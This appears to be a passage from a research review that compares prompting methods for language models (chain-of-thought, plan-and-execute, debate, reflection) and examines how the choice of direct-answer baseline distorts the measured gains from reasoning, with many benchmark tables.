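| Benchmark | Best single method | Score / tokens | Chosen per task: score / tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Chain-of-thought | 93.2 / 396 | 93.6 / 517 |
| MATH | Plan-and-execute | 52.1 / 10,521 | 52.4 / 2,560 |
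| HumanEval | ReAct | 90.1 / 3,422 | 88.5 / 846 |
| Trivia, 5 questions | Graph version | 64.6 / 3,432 | 59.2 / 2,903 |
| Trivia, 10 questions | Graph version | 64.1 / 6,596 | 55.7 / 1,462 |
| HotpotQA | Graph version | 65.5 / 6,600 | 65.3 / 1,640 |

On four of the six tests, the selection prompt scored within two points of the best method or slightly above it. About 85 percent of its final answers came from single-call methods. Liu and colleagues wrote the prompt after studying results on these same tests, but they also tried it on DROP, which they had not used before. It scored 74.3 percent there, between chain-of-thought (72.4) and plan-and-execute (75.3).

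The token counts appear to leave out the choosing and rating steps. Every question needs at least three calls, yet the reported averages range from 1.1 to 2.3 calls. The selection prompt is more than 200 words long, and the model writes a paragraph of analysis before it picks. The method probably uses well over 1,000 tokens per GSM8K question, which would be far more than plain chain-of-thought uses, for a gain of 0.4 points. On MATH it would still use far fewer tokens than plan-and-execute.

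The rating step helps on code, where removing it lowered the HumanEval score from 88.5 to 86.0 percent. But it can't reliably catch wrong facts, because the same model does the rating. One trivia item asked for the 1990s science-fiction series with James Belushi that began as a Bruce Wagner comic strip, which is *Wild Palms*. The first story called it "The Last Precinct" and also mistook Bob Dylan's Highway 61 for Route 66. The model rated that story 0.65, but it criticized the flow and character development, not these errors. The second story called the series "The Tenth Dimension" and received 0.95. This weakness may explain why the method lost 5 to 8 points on the trivia task, which depends almost entirely on facts.

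### A stronger planner or a stronger executor

Plan-and-execute can use one model to write the plan and another to carry it out. Liu and colleagues tested the graph version on MATH with three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), in all nine combinations of planner and executor. Accuracy rose much more with the size of the executor than with the size of the planner. Executors with extra training in reasoning did better at every size. The main difficulty for the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter planners was producing a plan in the required format. Reasoning training reduced this problem at those two sizes but led to more invalid plans at 14 billion.

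They recommend a strong model for execution and a basic one for planning. The executor always sees the original question in their setup, so a strong one can probably solve the problem despite a poor plan.

The advice may not carry over to tasks where the plan decides which tools to use. In *PEAR* (2025), a test of agents that use tools, a weak planner lowered scores more than a weak executor did. The system scored about 30 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, even with a better executor, and about 50 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner.

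A more capable model isn't always a better planner either. In *DCAS* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter executor scored 57.8 percent with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54.2 to 56.0 percent with plans from the more capable Opus 4.5. One explanation in the paper is that Opus's plans assumed reasoning that the smaller model couldn't do. In *Memento* (2025), the reasoning model o3 scored 70.9 percent when GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, planned for it, and 63.0 percent when it planned for itself. As a planner, o3 often answered directly without a plan or wrote plans too long to be useful.

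### Plan-and-execute and debate on a 7-billion-parameter model

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar comparison on Pangu-7B, an open model with a switchable "thinking" mode in which it reasons before answering. They tested four workflows:

- **Plan-and-execute.** One call writes a plan, and a second call carries out the whole plan.
- **Reflection.** The model answers, criticizes its answer and revises it.
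- **Interactive debate.** Several copies of the model answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the most common answer wins.
- **Adversarial debate.** One copy defends an answer, another opposes it, and a third decides.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Thinking was off in every row except the last. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice questions in grade-school science.

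| Method | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 61.7 | 86.9 | 84.1 |
| Plan-and-execute | 63.4 | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| Reflection | 67.8 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
| Interactive debate | 62.1 | 90.3 | 85.4 |
| Adversarial debate | 48.4 | 82.5 | 78.7 |
| Single reply with thinking | 65.9 | 90.0 | 95.7 |

Plan-and-execute cut the number of failed programs on HumanEval from 26 to 12 but raised the number of wrong science answers from 154 to 242. Answering the science questions requires knowing a fact and choosing between options, so there is little to plan. Reflection improved all three scores.

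Adversarial debate lowered all three, possibly because its prompt tells the opposing copy of the model "You disagree with my answer" whether or not the answer is right. When the first answer is correct, the judge therefore reads an argument for a wrong one.

With thinking switched on, a single call scored higher on HumanEval than any workflow did. Adding a workflow to thinking gave mixed results. Plan-and-execute lowered the GSM-Hard score by 1.4 points and reflection lowered the HumanEval score by 4.3, while interactive debate raised the ARC-Challenge score by 1.5.

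The HumanEval results seem to contradict those of Liu's team, whose plan-and-execute scored almost 4 points below chain-of-thought. But the two studies used different models and different versions of plan-and-execute. Liu's version runs each subtask in a separate call, so the code can be split across several replies. In Li and colleagues' version, one call receives the whole plan and writes the whole program.

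Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, also found that planning helped with code and hurt on arithmetic. They compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on GPT-4.1. One workflow, Jarvis, plans a task, assigns the parts and then carries them out. It raised the HumanEval score from 85.0 to 88.8 percent, but nearly doubled the wrong answers on GSM8K, from 5.8 to 11.3 per 100. Over ten benchmarks, Jarvis used about a third as many tokens as the single agent, which could take up to 15 steps per task.

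In the same study, Fu and colleagues compared the first and final answers to 371 GSM8K problems in one run of ChatEval, a debate workflow. The debate corrected 6 wrong answers but changed 36 right answers to wrong ones.

In Li's experiments, failed attempts used more tokens than successful ones. On ARC-Challenge without thinking, most attempts used either 2,000 to 4,000 tokens or 6,000 to 10,000, and the failures were concentrated in the upper group. Some debates used about 70,000 tokens. The pattern also held on GSM-Hard and HumanEval, and with thinking on. Li and colleagues attribute it to hard questions, on which the model writes more and still fails, so a shorter reply would not necessarily have been right. An unusually long attempt is still a warning sign, so a program could stop it at a fixed limit and pass the question to a stronger model.

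## Step-by-step prompting against direct answers across models and subjects

In the six-method comparison on GPT-4o-mini, chain-of-thought beat the direct answer by a wide margin on math but by about 3 points or less on the other tasks. A method that splits a problem into parts has to beat chain-of-thought to justify its extra calls, but on many subjects chain-of-thought barely beats a direct answer.

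### Large gains on math and logic

For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that had compared chain-of-thought with direct answers on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it.

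They then ran both prompts themselves, without worked examples, on 20 datasets and 14 models ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column shows how much chain-of-thought reduced the number of questions missed.

| Type of question | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 22.6 | 50.2 | 36% |
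| Symbolic (mostly formal logic) | 45.2 | 56.1 | 20% |
| Knowledge (school and university subjects) | 73.3 | 77.5 | 16% |
| Soft reasoning (such as short murder mysteries) | 58.3 | 60.3 | 5% |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 4% |

The gain on math is more than twice the published average, possibly in part because the researchers checked that direct answers came within the first 60 characters, which left the model no room to reason first. The gain would probably be larger without GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they count as math. Models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o mini scored between 18 and 28 percent on it with either prompt, about the same as guessing among four options.

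Chain-of-thought made some models less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 80.3 to 76.8 percent on commonsense questions, and Qwen 2 7B lost 5 points on soft reasoning. Outside math and formal logic, Sprague's team compared chain-of-thought with direct answers on 182 pairs of a model and a dataset and found a statistically significant gain in 59. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, or its harder version, MMLU-Pro.

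The MMLU gains also came mostly from math. Questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's reply accounted for as much as 95 percent of the improvement. On the rest, step-by-step prompting and direct answers did almost equally well. Business questions were among those that improved, because many of them involve calculations about money. The equals sign is useful for analyzing results but a poor way to decide in advance which questions need reasoning, since it may appear only after the model has begun to calculate.

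Adding worked examples rarely changed which datasets benefited from chain-of-thought. The exception was a task about assigning people to jobs, where the final step is easier to show than to explain in an instruction. Without an example, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 48.8 percent with chain-of-thought and 55.2 percent with a direct answer. With one, those scores were 90.0 and 54.4 percent.

### Planning the solution and carrying it out

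Sprague's team also tested which part of the work benefits from written steps. The model first wrote a plan, as a Python program for math problems and as a set of formal statements for logic problems. For example, if Courtney counted 48 people at an event and had overstated the number by 20 percent, the program would divide 48 by 1.2 to find the actual number. The team then compared having the model answer directly from the plan, having it work through the plan step by step, and having a program such as the Python interpreter run the plan.

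On many datasets, having a plan and then answering immediately gave only a small part of the gain from chain-of-thought. Working through the steps gave much more of it, especially on math, and running the plan in a program did better still in most cases. So the written steps help mainly with calculating and keeping track of results, which ordinary software does more reliably.

This fits the error counts from the Plan-and-Solve experiment, in which few of GPT-3's errors under step-by-step prompting were in calculation. Writing out the steps had apparently already helped the model get much of the arithmetic right.

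### Six models on seven benchmarks

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, covered fewer subjects but newer models. They started from HELM, a Stanford evaluation framework whose public leaderboard usually gives every model the same fixed prompt. They compared HELM's plain prompt with four others built on a common template:

- the template alone
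- the template with an instruction to reason step by step
- the same, with worked examples that a program called BFRS chose
- the same, with examples and a rewritten instruction that a program called MIPROv2 chose

BFRS runs the model on training questions and keeps some that the model answered correctly as candidate examples. It then tries 16 sets of up to three examples and keeps the set that scores best on separate questions. MIPROv2 searches in a similar way but also has a model propose new instructions.

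The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over seven benchmarks with 5,351 questions in all.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Template alone | Step by step | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
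| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| Average | 60.5 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.2 |

Step-by-step prompting reduced the number of questions missed from 39.5 to 33.8 per 100, or by about a seventh, which brought accuracy to 66.2 percent. The two optimizers, which search for better examples and instructions, averaged 66.3 percent, so the search added almost nothing.

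o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, scored 73.2 percent without the instruction to reason and 72.7 percent with it. Its improvement over HELM's prompt came from the template. On GPQA, the template alone raised its score from 57.6 to 66.6 percent, possibly because the replies became easier to score.

The instruction to reason helped most when the task required calculation. Averaged over the six models, it added 9.6 points to the template's score on MedCalc-Bench, where the model works out a medical value from a patient's notes. It added only 2.7 points on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 2.3 on Medec, where the model must find errors in clinical text. Aali and colleagues think the models already did nearly as well as they could on HeadQA and lacked the medical knowledge for Medec.

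On GSM8K the gain was only 3.0 points, surprisingly small for a math benchmark. One reason is that the models probably often reasoned without being asked to. GPT-4o scored 84.6 percent with the template alone, compared with 53.3 percent when Xu's team had it give only the answer. Another reason is that replies were limited to under 200 tokens. GPT-4o's reasoning on these problems averaged 205 tokens in Xu's test, so the limit would have cut off many solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 83.3 percent with step-by-step prompting, far below the 95.8 percent that Xu's team measured for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benefit of reasoning is therefore probably larger than the gain measured here, at least on problems that need long solutions.

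Another test on MedCalc-Bench kept the instructions and examples the same and changed only whether the model reasoned. With reasoning, GPT-4o's average rose from 19.9 to 26.8 percent and Qwen3 4B's rose from 8.7 to 21.7 percent. The examples alone therefore do not explain the improvement for these two models.

The optimizers can also lower accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2 produced a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B that scored 56.5 percent, 12 points below the plain step-by-step instruction. MIPROv2 had only 35 questions on which to compare prompts, and with that few questions the 95 percent interval around a score of 68 percent is about 15 points either way.

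The overall gain from step-by-step prompting is very unlikely to be chance. Aali's team pooled all models and benchmarks and applied an exact test to the answers that changed. The pooled pairs of answers are not fully independent because six models answered the same questions, but a gain of 5 points over more than 5,000 questions would very likely remain significant under a stricter test.

They also call step-by-step prompting the most cost-effective method because it adds 164 tokens to the prompt, while the optimized prompts add more than 1,700. But they count only prompt tokens and leave out the written reasoning, which accounts for most of the cost of chain-of-thought.

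### The same question 25 times

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton business school report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, 25 times with each prompt. The direct prompt told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking", and the chain-of-thought prompt told it to think step by step. Repeating the questions let them report both the average score and how many questions a model got right every time.

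Average accuracy rose with step-by-step prompting for all five ordinary models. The gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Consistency often fell, however. The share of the 198 questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 trials dropped by 17.2 points, or 34 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only ordinary model to improve significantly on this stricter measure, by 10.1 points, or 20 questions.

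An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a test has 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones. When the model answers directly, it gets every easy question right and has a 20 percent chance on each hard one. Reasoning raises its chance on each hard question to 40 percent but lowers its chance on each easy one to 95 percent.

| Measure | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
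| Average accuracy | 52% | 62% |
| Questions right in at least 13 of 25 trials | 40 | 49 |
| Questions right in all 25 trials | 40 | 11 |

The average rises by 10 points because the hard questions gain 12 correct answers per 100 while the easy ones lose only 2. But if the model has a 95 percent chance of answering an easy question correctly, it has only a 28 percent chance (0.95²⁵) of doing so 25 times in a row, so it now misses most of the easy questions at least once in 25 tries.

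The slips probably come from the length of the reply. A direct answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, and a model that gives the right letter a probability close to 1 will pick it nearly every time. A reasoned reply involves hundreds of choices, each with some randomness, so a few replies will make a mistake along the way and carry it through to the end.

The all-25 measure is very strict. A question that the model gets right 98 percent of the time passes only 60 percent of the time. Pass@5 is too lenient, because it needs only one correct answer in five. For someone who asks each question once, the average is the right measure. The all-25 measure matters more when the same question comes up repeatedly and users expect a correct answer each time.

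The three reasoning models gained less from step-by-step prompting than ordinary models did. It raised the average score by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini answered correctly in all 25 trials also fell by 26. Step-by-step requests took the reasoning models 20 to 80 percent longer than direct ones, an increase of 10 to 20 seconds. Ordinary models took 35 to 600 percent longer, an increase of 5 to 15 seconds.

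Meincke's team also sent the question with no instruction about reasoning or format. Most models wrote some reasoning anyway, and adding "Think step by step" made little difference. The team concludes that the instruction is still useful mainly for older or smaller models that don't reason unless asked.

### Worked examples and overlong reasoning

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* that some smaller reasoning models did benefit from chain-of-thought prompts. They tested open models that DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. Each model received math problems alone, with "Let's think step by step", or with five worked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models, with the prompts in that order. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and its 2024 edition has 30 problems.

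| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 5.7 / 32.8 / 31.3 | 14.4 / 37.7 / 55.4 | 3.3 / 3.3 / 6.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.2 / 79.4 / 69.1 | 64.3 / 68.4 / 66.7 | 36.7 / 3.3 / 23.3 |
| 32 billion | 82.7 / 92.0 / 83.2 | 42.3 / 75.6 / 79.0 | 10.0 / 13.3 / 43.3 |

The largest model solved 3 AIME problems without examples, 13 with five examples and 17 with one. Ge's team attributes the improvement to less overthinking. The model wrote phrases such as "Wait" to reconsider its work an average of 414 times per problem without examples, but fewer than three times with five. The examples seem to have shown it how to write a short, orderly solution.

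The effect was not general, though. On AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 11 problems without help, 7 with examples and only 1 with "Let's think step by step".

The direct scores are also suspiciously low, which probably exaggerates the gains. A reasoning model that solves only 6 percent of grade-school problems is most likely not working as intended. Ge and colleagues sent each problem with only the labels "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it, and many replies contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. In those cases the examples may have helped merely by getting the model to reason at all. The hundreds of reconsiderations may have been loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Ge's team had the model always choose the most likely next token, which makes such loops more common.

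A prompt may have less to fix under better conditions, as with the planning instruction in Struppek's tests of Qwen3. Ge's results are better evidence that an example can make up for a poor prompt in a small reasoning model than that examples help reasoning models in general.

### What the developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, an undated guide written around the o3 and o4-mini models, advises against chain-of-thought prompts for reasoning models. Because these models already reason internally, it says, an instruction to think step by step may not help and can sometimes hurt. It suggests trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few only for more complex requirements.

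The company's newer guide, *Using GPT-6*, has no advice on step-by-step prompts. Customers control the amount of reasoning with the reasoning effort setting, which runs from low to max for GPT-6.1 Sol. They can't switch reasoning off for that model or the larger GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, also relies on an effort setting. Reasoning is always available on Anthropic's newest large models, and the model adjusts the amount to the setting and the difficulty of the question. Most of these models answer easy questions directly, but Fable 5.2 reasons before almost every reply at high effort and above. The guide recommends numbered instructions when the order or completeness of the steps matters. It also recommends a few well-chosen worked examples, which it says improve accuracy and consistency.

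Those numbered instructions tell the model what to do rather than how it should think. According to an older Anthropic page, Claude often does better with a general request to think deeply about a problem than with a list of reasoning steps to follow.

Limiting output length is riskier with these models than with older ones. In Anthropic's system, the maximum token count covers both the reasoning and the visible reply, and the model stops when it reaches that limit. If the reasoning uses all the tokens, the user gets no answer, and an evaluator who counts only correct replies will record a miss.

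### Wrong answers when a model may decline

None of the comparisons above lets models decline a question and counts those refusals separately from wrong answers. Sprague et al. come closest by reporting how often the scoring program could not find an answer in a reply. On MMLU-Pro, it found no answer in 13.1 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's chain-of-thought replies but only 1.0 percent of its direct ones. On GSM8K, it found no answer in 12.7 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's direct replies and almost none of its chain-of-thought ones. Replies that the program cannot read can therefore distort the comparison in either direction.

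A prompt can raise both accuracy and the number of wrong answers if it makes a model decline fewer questions. Suppose a model answering directly gets 60 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines 25. If it reasons first and declines less often, it might get 70 right and 25 wrong, and decline 5. Accuracy rises by 10 points, but users also receive 10 more wrong answers.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes models less likely to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on questions they should not answer, found that reasoning models were more accurate than ordinary ones but worse at recognizing these questions. Because this compares two kinds of model, it does not show that a step-by-step prompt has the same effect on an ordinary model. Instructing models to decline when appropriate made both kinds do so more often, without a significant rise in needless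 refusals.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives models questions about images with a basic prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt or a third variant, and combines each with different instructions about declining to answer. The strongest instruction warns that mistakes could have extreme consequences and tells the model to say "I Don't Know" unless it is very confident. Counting right, wrong and declined answers separately for each combination would show whether written reasoning reduces mistakes or just replaces refusals with guesses.

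## How the direct-answer baseline changes the measured gain

The gain from chain-of-thought is accuracy with written reasoning minus accuracy with a direct answer. If the model reasons in writing even when asked for only the answer, the direct score already includes part of the benefit of reasoning, so the measured gain is too small.

Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning before it answered in the direct-answer baseline. In those 16, the researchers asked for the answer alone, showed examples with answers but no reasoning, or just posed the question, and then scored whatever the model wrote. Ariel and colleagues also measured how much this matters.

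### Requested and forced answers

Each model answered every question in three ways. The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step". The *requested baseline* asked for the final answer without any working, but did not restrict what the model wrote. The *forced baseline* made the same request, but the evaluator also wrote the start of the model's reply, up to where the answer belongs, and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

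One MATH-500 question asks what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. With chain-of-thought, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 218 tokens and gave the right answer, 3/2. When asked for only the answer, it wrote 84 tokens, explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. When the evaluator wrote the start of the answer for it, the model wrote "10 × 3/2" and got the question wrong.

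The main panel had 29 open-weight (downloadable) models of up to 35 billion parameters. They were tested on GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. The team ran each condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, because small changes in wording affect scores. They held back HotpotQA until the other analyses were complete, to test whether the findings carried over. They also repeated the experiment on six larger models, of up to 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship, which still lets customers turn off its reasoning mode and write the start of its reply.

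### How often models reasoned anyway

A requested answer counts as long if it runs past 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, the models gave long answers to 43 percent of questions on GSM8K, 43 percent on MATH-500 and 32 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0 percent for some models to 100 percent for others.

Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A language model judged 2,525 of the requested answers and found a reasoning step in 63 percent of the long ones on GSM8K, 68 percent on MATH-500 and 44 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Short answers almost never contained a step. On GSM8K, 43 percent of the "direct" answers were long and 63 percent of those contained a step, so roughly a quarter of all "direct" answers included real working.

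That working improved accuracy on the MATH-500 questions that drew a long requested answer. Models got 38.0 percent of these questions right with the requested answer, 17.7 percent with a forced answer and 46.9 percent with chain-of-thought. On the questions that drew a short requested answer, they got 24.3 percent right with the requested answer and 27.9 percent with a forced one.

How often a model's replies contain visible reasoning depends heavily on the kind of question. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The table gives the share of replies that still contained visible reasoning.

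| Type of question | Reasoning off, no further instruction | Also told to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended math | 99.7% | 62% |

The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B the same math questions rewritten in different formats, with its reasoning mode off. It reasoned in 37 percent of replies when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87 percent when it had to choose from several options, and 90 percent when it had to produce the answer itself. A direct-answer baseline is therefore least reliable on open-ended math, the kind of task chain-of-thought helps most.

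Training may be part of the cause. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models trained to work in both thinking and no-thinking modes still do some reasoning in the no-thinking mode. Changing the training recipe cut the length of no-thinking replies on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585.

### One model, two gains

Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both math benchmarks, and it was one of the models that reasoned even when asked not to. The table shows how many questions it missed in a sample of 100 from each benchmark. A long answer is one of more than 16 tokens, or more than 64 on HotpotQA.

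| Benchmark | Forced | Requested | Chain-of-thought | Long requested answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.8 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 76% |
| MATH-500 | 16.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 76% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24.1 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 39% |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.5 | 34.0 | 1% |

Measured against requested answers, chain-of-thought removes about a quarter of the model's misses on GSM8K. Against forced answers, it removes more than 60 percent.

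Ariel and colleagues then ran the model on all 398 numeric MATH-500 problems. Chain-of-thought scored 2.7 points higher than requested direct answers (95 percent interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points higher than forced ones (12.5 to 19.5). When asked for a direct answer, the model gave a long one on 79 percent of these problems.

A short derivation connects the two gains. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought, F accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Requested accuracy is then wC + (1 − w)F, and subtracting it from C gives

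gain over requested answers = (1 − w) × (C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, 1 − w is 0.21 and C − F is 16.0, so the formula predicts a gain of about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The long answers therefore account for most of the 13-point disagreement.

In principle, the formula can also estimate the forced gain for a published study that reports only a requested gain and the length of the replies. Dividing 2.7 by 0.21 gives about 13 points, somewhat below the true 16.0. The division also magnifies sampling noise, widening the interval from 1.5 to 3.9 points to roughly 7 to 19. If every requested answer is long, the requested gain contains no information about the forced gain.

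### Which models seem to gain most

Models differ so much in how often they reason without being asked that the choice of baseline can change which of two models appears to benefit more. Suppose one model gains 40 points over forced answers but answers at length 80 percent of the time, while another gains 20 points and answers at length 10 percent of the time. By the formula, their gains over requested answers are 8 and 18 points, so the second model now appears to benefit more.

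In the panel, switching the baseline reversed the order of 20 percent of model pairs on GSM8K, 21 percent on MATH-500 and 18 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of these reversals involve models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines also changed order. Changing only the prompt template reversed 4 to 8 percent of pairs. Among the six larger models, switching the baseline reversed 9 of 45 comparisons.

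The correction works well on MATH-500, cutting misordered pairs from 84 to 24 (out of 406), but less well on GSM8K, cutting them from 83 to 48. Its two assumptions hold only roughly. In the median model, long requested answers on MATH-500 closed only about half of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy.

The correction failed on HotpotQA. Answers there are often long names, so a reply of more than 16 tokens usually contains no reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added a median of only 0.7 points, so tiny differences could reorder the models. Switching baselines changed the order of 21 percent of model pairs, but switching templates under the same baseline also changed the order of 13 percent.

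Some published conclusions also depend on the baseline. Kojima's team reported that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. Among eight model series released in several sizes, this held on MATH-500 for seven with requested answers but only four with forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held for six with requested answers and all eight with forced ones. Sprague's team found that symbolic tasks gain more than language tasks, and this held with both baselines.

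The effect of few-shot prompting changed sign depending on whether direct answers were requested or forced. Ariel and colleagues put five solved questions, with answers but no reasoning, before each GSM8K question. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points with requested answers and rose by 2.9 points with forced ones. The examples led the models to answer briefly, which cut the share of long requested answers from 44 to 4 percent. Losing that reasoning lowered accuracy more than the examples raised it. Forced answers avoided this loss because they contained no reasoning in the first place.

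The wording of the request has a similar effect. When the prompt gave no instruction about working, every requested answer on GSM8K was long, and switching the baseline reversed half of all pairs. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were long. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 percent under all six wordings.

### Which baseline to use

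The requested baseline suits a team that will ask its model for short answers, since its users will also receive any reasoning the model includes. The forced baseline is better for a researcher who wants to know what written reasoning contributes.

Using the wrong baseline can substantially reduce the benefit of chain-of-thought. Ariel's team imagined a company that can afford chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and gives it to those with the largest gains. If the company deploys with requests, choosing models by forced gains instead of requested gains loses 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500. Multiplying each forced gain by 1 − w removes nearly all of that loss, and on math, the lengths of answers to 50 questions are enough to estimate w. A company that doesn't yet know how it will deploy can split its trial questions between the two baselines.

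Forcing an answer could also understate what a model can do without reasoning. The "10 × 3/2" reply, for example, contains the right number inside the wrong expression. But the effect generally seems small. When models chose to answer briefly, the median model's requested answers scored within 0.1 points of its forced answers to the same questions on MATH-500, and 3.4 points below them on GSM8K.

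Individual models differ from this in both directions. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 62.6 percent on HotpotQA when asked and 55.0 percent when forced, mostly because of its short answers. Qwen3.5-122B scored 40.2 percent on GSM8K when asked and 51.2 percent when forced. When asked, Qwen usually left its answer out of the box that the prompt required, so a scoring program that reads only the box would have given it 11.4 percent and made the gain from chain-of-thought look almost 29 points larger than it was.

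A forced answer understates a model's accuracy in ordinary use. For the four models that Lei and colleagues could test this way, beginning the reply for the model cut accuracy on open-ended math from 83.8 percent, with the reasoning mode off, to 32.8 percent. Some models reasoned after the forced answer and corrected it, but the researchers scored only the first answer.

The measured gain over a forced baseline can still be small when reasoning adds little. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that free reasoning raised forecasting accuracy by only 1.9 points over forced answers. On two-thirds of the questions, the forced answer matched the one the model most often reached by reasoning.

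### Which comparisons of planning prompts are exposed

The direct-answer baseline doesn't affect comparisons of Plan-and-Solve or least-to-most prompting with chain-of-thought. If P is accuracy with a planning prompt, C is accuracy with chain-of-thought and D is direct-answer accuracy, then (P − D) − (C − D) = P − C, so D cancels. A related problem remains when a model plans without being told to, as Qwen3 probably did in Struppek's tests. Those tests could measure the effect of the planning instruction but not the effect of planning itself.

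Problems with the direct-answer baseline can distort both a method's measured gain and its extra tokens per additional correct answer. The size of the distortion depends on what the model wrote in the baseline. Reply lengths and scores can help identify this.

| Comparison | How the researchers got the direct answer | Sign of reasoning in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (Chain of Draft) | Asked for it | None: 1.1 output tokens per GSM8K question |
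| Sprague and colleagues | Asked for it and checked that it came within 60 characters | Little room for any |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues (six methods) | Asked for it | Little on GSM8K: 106 tokens per question, prompt included |
| Aali and colleagues | Gave no instruction about reasoning | Strong: GPT-4o scored 31 points higher on GSM8K than in Xu's test |
| Liu, Li and colleagues (voting) | Posed the question alone | Likely: the strongest models did as well as with least-to-most prompting |

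The Chain of Draft figures are therefore sound on this point, even though the baseline only asked the model to answer directly. The small gains in the last two rows probably understate what reasoning contributes. The same goes for the ten-prompt study by Hebenstreit et al., whose direct condition posed the question alone, and possibly for the Pangu-7B experiments, where the "single reply" with thinking off could still contain visible reasoning.

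The Wharton tests by Meincke's team are probably less affected, because a similar request left reasoning in only about 5 percent of replies to multiple-choice questions in Lei's experiment. Early few-shot comparisons, such as those by Wei's team, also seem less affected than comparisons that use a request without examples, because answer-only examples nearly stop models from reasoning.

### When reasoning cannot be switched off

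Direct answers are becoming hard to get from the most capable models. OpenAI does not let customers switch reasoning off for GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol, though it does for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error if a customer tries to turn reasoning off, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 allows it except at the two highest effort settings. Google offers low, medium and high reasoning for Gemini 4 Argon, and no Gemini 4 model supports the "minimal" setting below them.

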